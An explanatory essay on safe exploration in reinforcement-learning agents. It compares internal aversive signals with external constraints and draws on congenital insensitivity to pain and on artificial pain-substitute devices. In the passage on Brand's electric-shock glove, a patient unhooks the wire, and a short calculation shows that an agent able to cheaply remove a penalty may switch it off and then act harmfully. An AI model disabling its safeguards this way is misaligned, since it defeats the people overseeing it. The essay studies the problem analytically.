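# Internal Aversive Signals and External Constraints for Safe Exploration in Learning Agents

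## What makes a safeguard internal or external to a learning agent?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine try unfamiliar actions and learn from them without causing unacceptable harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error instead of copying correct examples. Safeguards fall roughly into two groups. Internal safeguards give the system a signal of harm that works somewhat like pain or fear in an animal, so it learns to avoid whatever triggered the signal. External safeguards limit the system from outside, for example with a budget on the average harm it may cause or a component that stops dangerous commands before they reach the motors.

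A four-legged robot can learn to walk on level ground in about twenty minutes, as the one in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) did. At first it shuffled slowly backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and after fifteen it had settled into a more conservative gait that kept it balanced. Along the way it fell, and someone had to set it upright. If the robot had to learn on the landing at the top of a staircase instead, one of those falls might well send it to the bottom of the stairs, most likely early on, when it has learned least.

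### Why trial and error needs the error

The usual mathematical description of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent (here the program that controls the robot) observes a state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects them. For the robot, the state might hold its joint angles, its tilt and its distance from the top step, and the action might be a target position for each joint. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto mention in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, that researchers have rewarded walking robots in proportion to their forward motion.

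The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and may be partly random. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, usually measured by the return, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy. An action can earn a good reward and still lead to a state of very low value, as a long stride towards the top step does. But the agent relies on estimates of value that it learns from experience, and before any fall, nothing in those estimates marks the top step as worse than the rest of the floor.

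To find better actions, the agent must sometimes explore by taking ones that do not currently look best. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. García and Fernández observed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they try. With ε at 0.1, the robot acts at random about one step in ten, whether it is in the middle of the room or at the edge of the stairs.

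Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent, which learns from outcomes without modelling how the world works, cannot avoid a catastrophic action without prior knowledge until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the harm. A robot might therefore learn something about stairs from stumbling off a kerb, but this is not enough if the goal is to prevent all falls. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, reach the same conclusion from control theory. They argue that safe exploration is almost impossible if the agent knows nothing about how its surroundings respond, because it can only learn that a move is unsafe by making it. Their method therefore starts with a rough model that lists every outcome that might follow each action in each state. The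 agent stays where all the listed outcomes are safe, and the data it gathers there rule out some of the listed outcomes, which enlarges the region it can safely explore. The robot on the landing would need to know, before its first step, the maximum distance between where the controller aims its foot and where the foot comes down.

An agent can make its mistakes in a simulator instead, and Yang and colleagues note that a faithful simulator removes the need for safe exploration. Such simulators rarely exist for robots and self-driving cars. Saunders and colleagues add that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. Whether its safeguards are internal or external, an agent therefore needs some knowledge of harm before it starts, or it can acquire that knowledge only after a first harm has occurred.

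### Why cost gets its own number

The simplest way to teach the robot about stairs is to subtract a penalty from its reward each time it falls. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the extra reward from taking a risky route. Suppose the route along the edge of the landing earns 10 more units of reward per trip than the long way round, before any penalty, and ends in a fall once in fifty trips. A penalty of 400 per fall lowers the average reward by 8 per trip, so the edge route still earns more, while a penalty of 600 lowers it by 12 and makes the long way round better. The break-even penalty of 500 depends on the fall rate, which nobody knows before training and which changes as the robot's balance improves.

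In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei make two objections to combining task performance and safety in a single reward. First, a designer cannot check in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure safety during training. They propose keeping harm in a separate cost signal with its own threshold. They also expect this signal to carry over between tasks, since a cost for striking a human applies whichever gadget the agent is assembling, whereas a reward for assembling one kind of gadget is of little use for learning to assemble another.

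Brains may do something comparable. In *Pain*, a review of pain as a signal for learning and control, Seymour cites evidence that people learn values for pain and for relief in parallel. Seymour argues that this separation makes behaviour safer, because the pain values can track the worst case while the relief values track the best.

### Which harms count, and when

Definitions of safe learning differ on whether a robot that falls down the stairs two hundred times during training, and never afterwards, has learned safely. García and Fernández require safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and because of the "or", their definition includes methods that are safe only after learning ends. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the constraints to hold in both periods. Yang and colleagues use the term safe exploration only when every intermediate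 policy has to be safe as well as the final one.

A real robot can learn with few falls. The legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) had a separate safe policy that could take over from the one still learning. It practised an energy-saving gait for 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait for 29 minutes without falling. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes while learning to balance on two legs.

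Whether a few falls are acceptable while a robot learns depends on the damage a fall does. A small robot that falls on a mat loses a few seconds. For a full-scale humanoid of 30 to 80 kilograms, one uncontrolled fall can destroy sensors and damage motors beyond repair, according to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Saunders and colleagues distinguish sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones, which the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, including on the first day of training. For a car that is learning to drive, going too slowly is sub-optimal, while hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic.

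The list of catastrophes has to come from someone's view of what matters, and testing whether the agent can undo a mistake does not replace that judgement. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), which uses such a test, the agent learns to return to its starting point and aborts an attempt when it predicts that it could not get back. The method counts every failure to return as equally bad. *Leave no Trace* lists this as a limitation, since a robot that breaks a wine glass has done worse than one that pushes a block out of reach. Ray and colleagues object to the test more generally, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot that welds two parts together cannot undo the weld, and nobody wants it to.

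Even with the list settled, the point of no return can be hard to identify. Meng and colleagues needed to train a fall detector to distinguish a wobble from an unavoidable fall, but there is no sharp boundary between the two. They labelled the first two thirds of each recorded fall as safe and the last tenth of a second before impact as falling, and excluded the data in between from training. For the robot on the landing, a safeguard that waits until the fall is certain can only soften the impact.

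### Who sets the limit, and where does it act?

The biological distinction between nociception and pain helps sort the remedies. Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened damage to the body, while pain is an unpleasant experience. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* stresses that activity in sensory neurons does not by itself show that anyone is in pain.

Seymour also describes pain as the internal reinforcement signal from which the brain learns, distinct from the sensing that feeds it. A child who touches a hot stove pulls back at once, which limits the burn, but the larger benefit is that the child avoids touching stoves afterwards. A robot can have the sensing without the learning signal. For example, a tilt sensor that writes "fell" to a log file does not protect the robot until some part of the system uses the entry.

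Two questions sort those uses. Who sets the limit, and where does it act? There are three places where it can act.

A safeguard can act on the learning target, the number towards which the agent adjusts its value estimate. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) train a second network to predict imminent catastrophe and subtract its score from that target.

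A safeguard can restrict which policies are allowed. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the framework Ray and colleagues recommend, the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a set limit.

A safeguard can also act on the action the agent executes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a written safety specification and a coarse model of the agent's surroundings. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice after the agent makes it. Such rules can also cover less serious failures. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) imagines a wheeled robot whose faulty motor drive tends to fail after two right turns in a row, and a supervisor that forbids the second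 turn. Forbidding actions may keep the agent from ever visiting the states that the best policy passes through.

From here on, a safeguard is internal if it protects by changing the agent's own valuation, so that the agent comes to avoid the harm. It is external if something other than that valuation sets and enforces a limit.

| Safeguard | Who sets the limit | Where it acts | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
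| Intrinsic fear | The designer labels catastrophes; a network learns which states lead to them | Learning target | Internal |
| CMDP | The designer chooses the costs and the budget | Set of allowed policies, usually by way of the learning target | External limit, mostly internal enforcement |
| Shield | The designer writes a specification; an algorithm works out which actions satisfy it | Actions offered or executed | External |
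| Human supervisor who blocks and penalises | A person, case by case | Executed action and learning target | Both |

Where a safeguard acts is a better guide to its type than when it is used. Robotics papers often sort safeguards by time. For example, *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) contrasts training-time methods, which try to build safety into the policy, with filters that modify unsafe commands during deployment. But engineers also run filters while the agent is still learning, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) points out. García and Fernández instead separate methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores. They concede that the second group includes the first, because an agent with a different objective also explores differently.

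### Where the line blurs

The three places are less separate than they look in the table. *Guardian* (2025) defines safety by an external yes-or-no test on each state-action pair, and admits only policies that never choose an action the test rejects. Always blocking the rejected actions would have the same effect on behaviour. This equivalence does not hold for a budget on average cost, because no single action breaks the budget.

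The first column separates the methods less clearly, because a person decides what counts as harm in all four rows. Lipton and colleagues assume a known set of catastrophe states before learning starts, even though intrinsic fear looks like the agent's own emotion. Meng and colleagues train their humanoid to fall well by penalising impacts. They chose a weight of 1,000 for impacts on the head or hands and 0.5 for impacts on the torso, based on what each part costs to replace and how much the robot needs it. Critics of constrained learning say that it only moves the problem of specifying what we want from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that people can supply data for learning cost functions just as they do for rewards, and that "don'ts" may be easier to learn and reuse. Their reply is fair, though they offer the second point as a conjecture, and the criticism applies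 equally to hand-written penalties.

The CMDP is also partly internal and partly external, but for a different reason. Its limit on total cost comes from outside, but software usually enforces that limit by penalizing the agent for each unit of cost and adjusting the penalty until the total falls below the limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. To the agent, the fine is like any other penalty. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a constraint on how far a robot's torso could roll and pitch greatly reduced its falls during training by shaping what the robot learned, not by catching it in mid-fall.

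A safeguard is internal, in the narrow sense used here, if it protects the agent through what the agent has learned to value. Its physical location doesn't matter, so a thermal cut-out inside a motor is external. More surprisingly, so is a good part of an animal's own defence. Seymour describes innate responses to noxious stimulation that start within a few hundred milliseconds and override whatever else the animal was doing. A withdrawal reflex of this kind interrupts the current action much as a filter does, while the pain that follows influences the next decision. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary differently, counting as environment anything the agent cannot change at will. This includes reward, even though an animal computes it inside its own body. Their rule is useful for setting up a learning problem, but it would make pain external too.

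In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, when the agent proposes a catastrophic action, a human supervisor sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty. The substitution prevents the immediate harm, and the penalty discourages the agent from proposing the action again. The two can also be used separately. Saunders and colleagues penalized one group of agents without blocking their catastrophic actions.

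## How do people who cannot feel pain protect themselves, and when do their rules fail?

Congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) removes the body's own penalty for damage and leaves most of the learner intact, which comes close to an experiment that nobody could ethically run. A person with CIP has never felt a burn, a broken bone or an infected tooth as painful. Most can still feel touch, and many have normal intelligence, so they can understand that a hot stove burns a hand. They stay safe by following rules, some of which they learn from their parents and some from earlier injuries, while other people enforce the rest.

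### What the condition takes away

Schon, Parker and Woods (2018), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, estimate that congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) affects about one person in a million, based on fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom. They list seven genes in which faults cause CIP, all of which affect nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain (CIP)* (2025), a summary from the US National Organization for Rare Disorders, the nociceptors never develop or die early in some forms, and are present but do not respond in others. Most of the evidence here concerns three of the genes.

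The gene SCN9A codes for a sodium channel, a pore that nociceptors need to fire. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) traced the condition to this gene in six children from three families in northern Pakistan. The children could feel touch, tickle, pressure, warmth and cold, and they knew where their limbs were. They felt an examiner squeeze their Achilles tendon but did not find it unpleasant. Their parents, teachers and doctors considered them normally intelligent. People with this form of the condition often have no sense of smell.

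NTRK1 codes for a receptor that nociceptors need to survive while they develop. People with faults in this gene cannot feel pain or sweat, so doctors call their condition CIP with anhidrosis, or CIPA. Many cannot tell hot from cold, and most have some intellectual disability. PRDM12 also guides the development of nociceptors. People with faults in PRDM12 usually have normal intelligence, but they make few tears and lack the corneal reflex, the blink that follows a touch to the eye. Both forms leave people prone to infection with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

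### Injuries and deaths

All six children in the Pakistani families had bitten their lips or tongues badly before age four, and two had lost the last third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which doctors discovered only afterwards, because the child limped or stopped using a limb. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 patients and found self-injury in 19 and damage to the tongue and lips in 11. *Pain Relievers* (Hayasaki, 2018) reports that Steven Pete, an American with CIP, had broken 70 bones by age 37.

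The best figures on deaths come from the NTRK1 form. Klaitman, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Living without pain*, followed 63 patients at a hospital in southern Israel. Nine of them died between January 2014 and January 2023. Two of the nine had septic shock, and two others had a cardiac arrest after surgery. The doctors thought the cardiac arrests were probably due to faulty autonomic nerves, which regulate functions such as heart rate and sweating. In older observations, close to 20% of patients died before the age of three, but Abdel-bari, Fawzy and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, say that outcomes have since improved considerably.

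These numbers overstate the danger of painlessness alone, because many of the youngest patients die from overheating, which happens because they cannot sweat. *Silent Suffering* (Alshehri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with the NTRK1 form and normal intelligence who died of heat stroke at 37 in a hot region of southern Saudi Arabia.

The SCN9A form would give a fairer estimate, but nobody has a good count of early deaths among people who have it. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early mortality in the families they studied, but they were contrasting those families with mice that lack the channel and die shortly after birth, so their remark is weak evidence about teenagers. Schon and colleagues report that few males with CIP are older than 20, and link this to risk-taking, picking fights and extreme sports.

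### Who teaches the rules

In MEL Magazine's *What It's Like When Your Body Can't Feel Pain*, Pete says his parents trained him and his brother to say "ouch" whenever they hit something or something hit them, as a reminder to check for damage. He still does this at 41. The rule works because he can feel touch, so he notices the knock, and the habit makes him stop and look. Pete also says that repeated injuries taught him how much force or heat is too much, so when he slams his leg into something hard, he knows whether he has done damage.

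*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes a British girl who began biting her fingers while teething at six months. By the age of five she had stopped, after adults taught her and reasoned with her. She also gets upset when she sees blood. Unlike a rule, this reaction is itself unpleasant. If it makes her more careful, it is an internal aversive signal that starts in her eyes instead of her nociceptors, though it comes only after a wound has bled.

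Smell can help too. Jo Cameron, whose painlessness has a different genetic cause, noticed a burn on her arm because she smelled burning flesh, according to BBC Science Focus' *A genetic mutation could help us understand how to stop pain*. Many people with the SCN9A form cannot rely on smell, and Schon and colleagues warn that they may also fail to notice rancid food.

The table sets Pete's habit beside precautions that Schon and colleagues and NORD recommend.

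| Rule or check | Who carries it out | What replaces pain |
|---|---|---|
| Say "ouch" after a knock, then look for damage | The person, after parents teach the habit | Touch, then sight |
| Look for unnoticed injuries every day | Parents and carers | Cuts, swelling, a limp, a limb the child has stopped using |
| Get help after an accident at school even if the child seems fine | School staff, after the family tells them | Seeing or hearing about the accident |
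| Check body temperature | Parents | A thermometer or wearable sensor |
| See a dentist every six months and an orthopaedic surgeon every year | Specialists | Examination and X-rays |
| Fit stair gates, guard heaters, pad sharp edges | Parents | Nothing, because the barrier needs no signal |

Only the first of these depends on the person with CIP; parents and professionals do the rest, at least during childhood. A stair gate works whether or not the child understands it. Doctors also advise against jumping and contact sports, and suggest ballet, swimming or cycling to build strength, balance and body awareness. Schon and colleagues note that no agreed guidelines exist for treatment or surveillance, so the schedule rests on clinical experience.

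### Before a child can follow a rule

Pete chewed off the tip of his tongue when he was about six months old and teething. A baby that age is too young to understand why biting is dangerous. Babies who feel pain do not understand it either, but they let go because a hard bite hurts at once.

One of the infants whom Yu and colleagues treated began sucking and biting her lower lip at eight months. Adults tried covering the lip with medical tape and giving her a pacifier, but neither worked. When she reached the hospital at 15 months, parts of her lip and tongue were missing. For older children, dentists can smooth sharp teeth, remove them or fit a mouth guard.

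The Vibes' *The suffering of those who cannot feel pain* (2022) describes a father in Toulouse who realised something was wrong when his daughter, who was learning to walk, left trails of blood from her feet but showed no distress. According to The Conversation's *why don't some people feel pain?*, children with CIP have no fear of fires, cookers, knives or falling, because people learn that caution through pain. Their parents therefore have to supply knowledge of these dangers in advance, as designers must for a model-free agent.

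### Joints that break down without an accident

The "ouch" rule needs an event to trigger it, but a joint can be ruined without one. In a Charcot joint, the bone and cartilage break down while the joint becomes loose and unstable. Most people who twist an ankle limp for a few days, which keeps their weight off it, but someone with CIP walks normally. Small fractures can form beneath the cartilage, the ligaments slacken, and the joint starts to move further than it should, which causes more fractures. Eventually the joint surfaces collapse.

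*Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* (Bonanno, O'Keane and colleagues, 2025) describes a boy with the NTRK1 form who had a Charcot joint in his left ankle at three, his right ankle at six and his spine at fifteen. The early signs are warmth, redness and swelling, so a daily inspection may catch the problem. Bonanno and colleagues advise an X-ray whenever these signs appear, even if nobody remembers an injury. Treatment relies on braces and reduced activity, which take load off the joint much as a limp would.

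Missing pain may not fully explain Charcot joint damage. According to one theory, damaged autonomic nerves let too much blood flow into the bone, the body then breaks bone down faster than it should, and the weakened bone gives way under minor stress. The other theory is that the damage comes from repeated injuries the person does not feel. An experiment from the early 1900s supports the second theory. Researchers cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from cats' limbs. Numbness alone did not damage the joints, but cats that also underwent repeated trauma developed typical Charcot lesions. Bonanno and colleagues think both processes probably contribute.

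The SCN9A form usually leaves sweating and other autonomic functions intact, which makes it a useful comparison. *Case Report: Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a man with this form, seen at age 42, who had repeated small injuries and painless fractures before several of his joints became swollen, unstable and deformed in his thirties. His case suggests that missing pain can ruin joints without severe autonomic damage, though one patient is not enough to establish this.

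### Movements nobody makes on purpose

People often don't notice how much pain protects them, because they respond to it without deciding to. Miss C., a Canadian woman with CIP, apparently did not shift her weight when standing, turn over in her sleep or avoid postures that strain the joints. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall described her in *The Challenge of Pain* (1982), in a passage reproduced in *The Case of Miss C., the Woman Who Felt No Pain* (2014). She developed damage in her knees, hip and spine and had several operations. Her surgeon attributed the damage to her joints lacking the protection that pain usually gives. She died at 29 of massive infections, with extensive damage to her skin and bones.

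Miss C. could have made a rule to shift her weight every few minutes while standing, but she could not have followed such a rule in her sleep. Even when she was awake, she would not have known from a fixed timetable which joint was under strain.

People who cannot feel pain may also blink too little to protect their eyes. The parents of the infant who bit her lip recalled that she had blinked very little since birth, and by ten months her right eye had turned cloudy. Artificial tears and regular eye examinations replace some of the missing protection. The loss varies between patients, and the six Pakistani children still had their corneal reflex.

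A physical barrier can reduce harm during sleep, when a person cannot follow a rule. Abdel-bari and colleagues gave a hard acrylic guard for the upper teeth to a nine-year-old boy who bit his cheeks, lips and tongue at night. After six months, he was biting his lips and tongue much less, and an ulcer on his tongue had healed. This is a single case, and the diagnosis was presumptive because his parents declined genetic testing.

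These missing movements complicate the comparison between CIP and an artificial agent without a learned cost signal, because CIP can remove both the withdrawal reflex and the learning that normally follows. The eleven-year-old girl in Alshehri and colleagues' series did not withdraw from painful or hot stimuli anywhere on her body. When a child like her burns a hand badly, some of the damage comes from not pulling the hand away and some from not having learned from the last burn, and the case reports do not separate these two causes.

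### Injuries and illness under the skin

At about 33, Pete went down a snowy hill on an inflatable tube, flew into the air and landed with his legs folding over his head. He lay in the snow for a moment, then got up and walked away. About three months later, he was losing feeling in his left arm. A scan showed three fractures in his spine, which could have paralysed him. He knew he had fallen and had practised checking himself for injuries since childhood, but he could not see fractures in his spine.

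The British girl broke a bone in her foot when she was four. The foot was red and she showed no pain, so doctors mistook the fracture for cellulitis, a skin infection, and weeks passed before she had an X-ray. Schon and colleagues mention a woman whose pelvic fractures went undetected for some time after she gave birth. Cox and colleagues (2010) describe three Bedouin sisters. Swelling revealed one girl's broken shoulder, and a limp revealed another's broken shin. Without such outward signs, someone has to suspect an injury and order a scan to find it.

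Overexertion is hard to notice for similar reasons. When Pete works in his yard on a warm day, he gets no warning to stop before his body gives out, and he has had heat stroke a couple of times. He does feel tired, but he doesn't notice it if he is preoccupied.

Appendicitis is a standard worry, because abdominal pain is usually what sends people to a doctor. According to a Times Higher Education review of a book by Wall, the family of one Canadian girl with CIP watched for appendicitis, burns and broken bones. She died at 22 from osteomyelitis, a bone infection. There seems to be no published case of appendicitis in a person with CIP, so the closest evidence comes from people with schizophrenia, who often react less to pain. *Increased risk of perforated appendicitis in patients with schizophrenia and dementia* cites an earlier cohort in which the appendix burst more often in patients with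 schizophrenia than in others. Delay is a plausible cause, but these patients may reach a doctor late for many reasons besides a weaker reaction to pain.

### The boy who jumped from a roof

Cox and colleagues began their 2006 study because of a ten-year-old boy in Pakistan whom doctors knew from his street theatre. He put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. According to Scientific American's *MIND on Pain*, he also leapt out of trees to entertain people. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him.

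There is little evidence that applause or money outweighed a rule the boy knew. Cox and colleagues mention neither payment nor any rule he had learned, and they give him as an example of people who fail to learn to avoid severe risks. They could not test his DNA, but inferred that he probably had the SCN9A form because his mother carried one faulty copy of the gene.

Still, his history suggests how experience can mislead someone who feels no pain. Other children learn from small falls that big falls are dangerous, without having to try one. The boy could jump from a tree, land without pain and please his audience, so unless he checked for injuries afterwards, each jump would have seemed like a success. In reinforcement learning terms, he received the reward for each jump but could miss the penalty for injury, until a jump killed him.

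Knowing what hurts doesn't motivate a person to avoid it. The older of the six children had worked out which actions should cause pain well enough to pretend to be hurt after football tackles. Pete had another reason to be careless. Rules that protect the body in the long run are less persuasive to someone who expects to die young, and adults repeatedly told him that he was unlikely to reach 10, 13 or 18. He says this can make a person reckless.

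### When the people in charge rely on pain too

External protection can fail for the same reason as a person's own rules if caregivers also rely on pain as a warning. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a woman in her early twenties with the SCN9A form who was admitted to a psychiatric ward after an overdose and repeated self-harm. She also had a personality disorder and autistic traits. She had already had minor episodes of self-harm on the ward but still had access to sharp objects and boiling water. She then scalded herself so severely that she needed a specialist burns unit and intravenous antibiotics. She showed little sign of pain while staff examined and dressed the wound.

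Rangith argues that standard risk assessment relies on pain and distress to deter patients and to alert staff when self-harm is getting worse. Staff recognised the severity of this patient's injury late. Rangith recommends measures that do not depend on what the patient feels or reports, such as restricting access to hazards early, recording injuries on a map of the body and examining wounds on a schedule.

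The recommendation is sensible, but we cannot tell from this single case how much the missing pain contributed. People who feel pain also injure themselves severely on psychiatric wards, and continued access to boiling water would be dangerous for many patients who self-harm. The case does show that a second safeguard adds less protection than expected if it depends on the same signal as the first. The doctors who misread the British girl's broken foot made a milder version of this mistake. Under the advice to schools, staff avoid the mistake by acting on the accident itself, however well the child seems.

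### Does experience make people safer?

No study seems to have measured how often people with CIP injure themselves at different ages. Klaitman and colleagues come closest by comparing the need for surgery across age groups. Relative to children under two, the odds of needing surgery were about 34 times higher between the ages of two and ten, 49 times higher between ten and eighteen, and 11 times higher in adults. These estimates are very uncertain because the youngest group contained only four patients. For the ten-to-eighteen group, the plausible range runs from about 12 to 260. The drop in adulthood would fit with people learning to look after themselves, but surgery depends on infection and healing as well as new injuries, and the most badly affected patients may have died before adulthood.

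Individual histories differ. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman with the SCN9A form who injured her eyes and tongue and suffered burns and fairly minor fractures as a child, but had no other notable medical history before she gave birth. Pete, by contrast, broke his spine after three decades of practice. Medical journals probably publish more cases like Pete's, since people who manage well give doctors little to report.

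Learning difficulties make the NTRK1 cases hard to interpret, because a child who keeps getting hurt may not have understood or remembered the rules. But normal intelligence is not enough to prevent serious injury. The eleven-year-old in Alshehri and colleagues' series does well at an ordinary school, yet she has had multiple fractures, bone infections and a Charcot joint. Her younger sister, who has an IQ of 61, has had one reported fracture. We can learn little about how well either sister follows rules by comparing them, because they also differ in age and the faulty gene may weaken bone directly.

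It also appears that no published experiment has tested whether people with CIP learn fear normally. They might be unable to learn it, or they might only lack the painful experiences from which people usually learn it. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities without using pain, for example by pairing a coloured light with a loud, unpleasant noise and measuring whether the light alone later makes people sweat or startle. Measuring sweat would not work for people with the NTRK1 form, but most people with the SCN9A form could take part.

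## Can an artificial warning replace pain, and must it hurt?

People with CIP make up for missing pain with rules and other people's vigilance. An engineer might try to restore the signal with sensors that detect dangerous force and a device that alerts the wearer. Paul Brand, a British surgeon, spent about five years on this at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, and ended up giving people electric shocks before he abandoned the project. Four decades later, researchers in Manchester tried something similar for people with diabetes, using an insole with painless alerts, and far fewer of the patients' foot ulcers came back.

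### Brand's glove and sock

Leprosy destroys nerves near the skin, so over some years patients lose feeling in their hands and feet. Doctors used to think the disease made fingers and toes rot away, but Brand suspected patients were injuring themselves without noticing. According to Papagiannis, in *Paul Brand and the myth of rotting flesh*, Brand asked a group of young patients in India to inspect their limbs regularly and account for every new wound. They traced the wounds to splinters, tight shoes, hot stoves and rats that bit them in their sleep. Once they treated each wound early, almost no new deformities appeared.

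Inspection finds a wound only after it has happened. Brand moved to Carville in 1966 (International Leprosy Association, *Dr Paul Wilson Brand*), and there he set out to build a warning that would come before the wound. His team knew of no earlier attempt, according to Brand and Yancey's *The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), but others were working on such a warning at about the same time. *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric, 1969) describes a device that turned pressure on a numb finger into a tone whose pitch depended on the pressure.

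Engineers at Louisiana State University made Brand's sensors, metal disks smaller than a shirt button whose electrical resistance changed under pressure. It was hard to decide how much pressure should set off the alarm, partly because a grip that is safe on a fork is dangerous on broken glass. Brand's research had shown that the worst damage came from ordinary stresses repeated thousands of times, as in walking, and that a constant pressure of one pound per square inch could injure skin. Living tissue also adjusts its threshold. Inflammation makes an infected finger about ten times more sensitive, which discourages its owner from using it. The team settled for fixed thresholds of pressure and temperature, and built several sensors into a glove and a sock.

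The sensors wore out after a few hundred uses, so a set lasted one or two weeks. Each sensor cost about $450, and a patient who took a long walk around the hospital grounds could ruin a $2,000 sock. Brand could not afford to let anyone wear the glove for raking leaves or hammering, the jobs it was meant to make safe. Patients soon worried more about protecting the sensors than protecting their hands.

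### From a hum to an electric shock

The first warning was a sound, played through something like a hearing aid. It hummed at normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and shrieked at real danger. Short circuits often caused false alarms, so a patient who turned a screwdriver too hard would assume the shriek was another one and keep turning. Using blinking lights instead of sound worked no better.

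The team then tried a harmless but painful electric shock, delivered by a small coil that a graduate student had built. Patients couldn't feel a shock in their hands, so the team taped the coil under the armpit, a warm place where leprosy usually spares the nerves. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules rather than treat them as information about the hand.

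Brand dates his loss of hope to an incident in the hospital workshop. Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, was trying to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. He put some force behind the wrench, got a shock and jerked backward. He looked at the bolt for a moment, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

After the project had spent more than a million dollars, Brand concluded that any system that left patients free to choose would fail. He thought real pain protects people because it is unpleasant and nobody can switch it off.

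His conclusion goes further than his evidence. Brand and Yancey published the story about twenty years after the events and do not say how often patients obeyed the alarms. Patients had fairly good reason to distrust a device that kept raising false alarms. The shock did make Charles pause and consider the bolt before deciding it was worth the risk. He turned the protection back on afterwards, so he presumably still wanted it.

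A little arithmetic shows why he might do this. Suppose that loosening the bolt is worth 5 to Charles, that the likely injury to his hand counts 4 against it because it may never happen and won't hurt if it does, and that a shock counts another 3 against it. Forcing the bolt then leaves him 2 worse off than walking away if the wire is connected, but 1 better off if it is disconnected. An agent that can remove a penalty with almost no effort may do that first and then take the harmful action anyway.

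People who feel pain also override it, though they usually need help. Brand and Yancey give the example of Bob Gross, a basketball player whose team doctor injected a strong painkiller into his badly injured ankle so that he could play. A bone in the ankle snapped during the game, and Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed.

Brand had more success with a check that did not rely on the patient's motivation. After hearing him lecture, John Davidson, who ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta, made every patient take off their shoes and socks at every visit so that a podiatrist could look at their feet. Davidson found that 150 of his patients had had amputations in the previous year, most of them without the clinic's knowledge. Brand and Yancey report that the clinic soon halved its amputation rate. There was no comparison group, but the check plausibly helped, because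 patients who feel no pain rarely report an ulcer while it is small.

### Insoles that warn of pressure

Diabetes can also destroy the nerves in the feet, and patients who stand or sit in one position for too long may not notice the pressure that starts an ulcer. Manchester Metropolitan University (2019) reported on a trial of an insole that tracks this pressure and prompts the wearer to shift position or take weight off the foot. The system reduced ulcer recurrence by 71% over 18 months. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Prevention of foot ulcer recurrence in diabetes patients using plantar pressure biofeedback*, it was a randomised controlled trial at several sites in Manchester and the north-west of England, funded by Diabetes UK. The number of ulcers the insole prevented depends on how often they recur without it, which the percentage alone does not show.

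A related paper, *An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures* (Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), examined how the alerts changed behaviour by comparing patients who received them with patients who did not, also over 18 months. The review *Stepping Forward* reports that the 46 patients all had nerve damage and a previous ulcer, and that the alerts combined sound, light and vibration. The groups differed clearly only after 16 weeks, by which time the patients without alerts were having more spells of high pressure. Those with alerts had learned to take the weight off before the alert came.

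In other words, the patients had begun to avoid the warning itself. An alert that starts as outside information can come to act somewhat like an internal aversive signal, even though it causes no pain.

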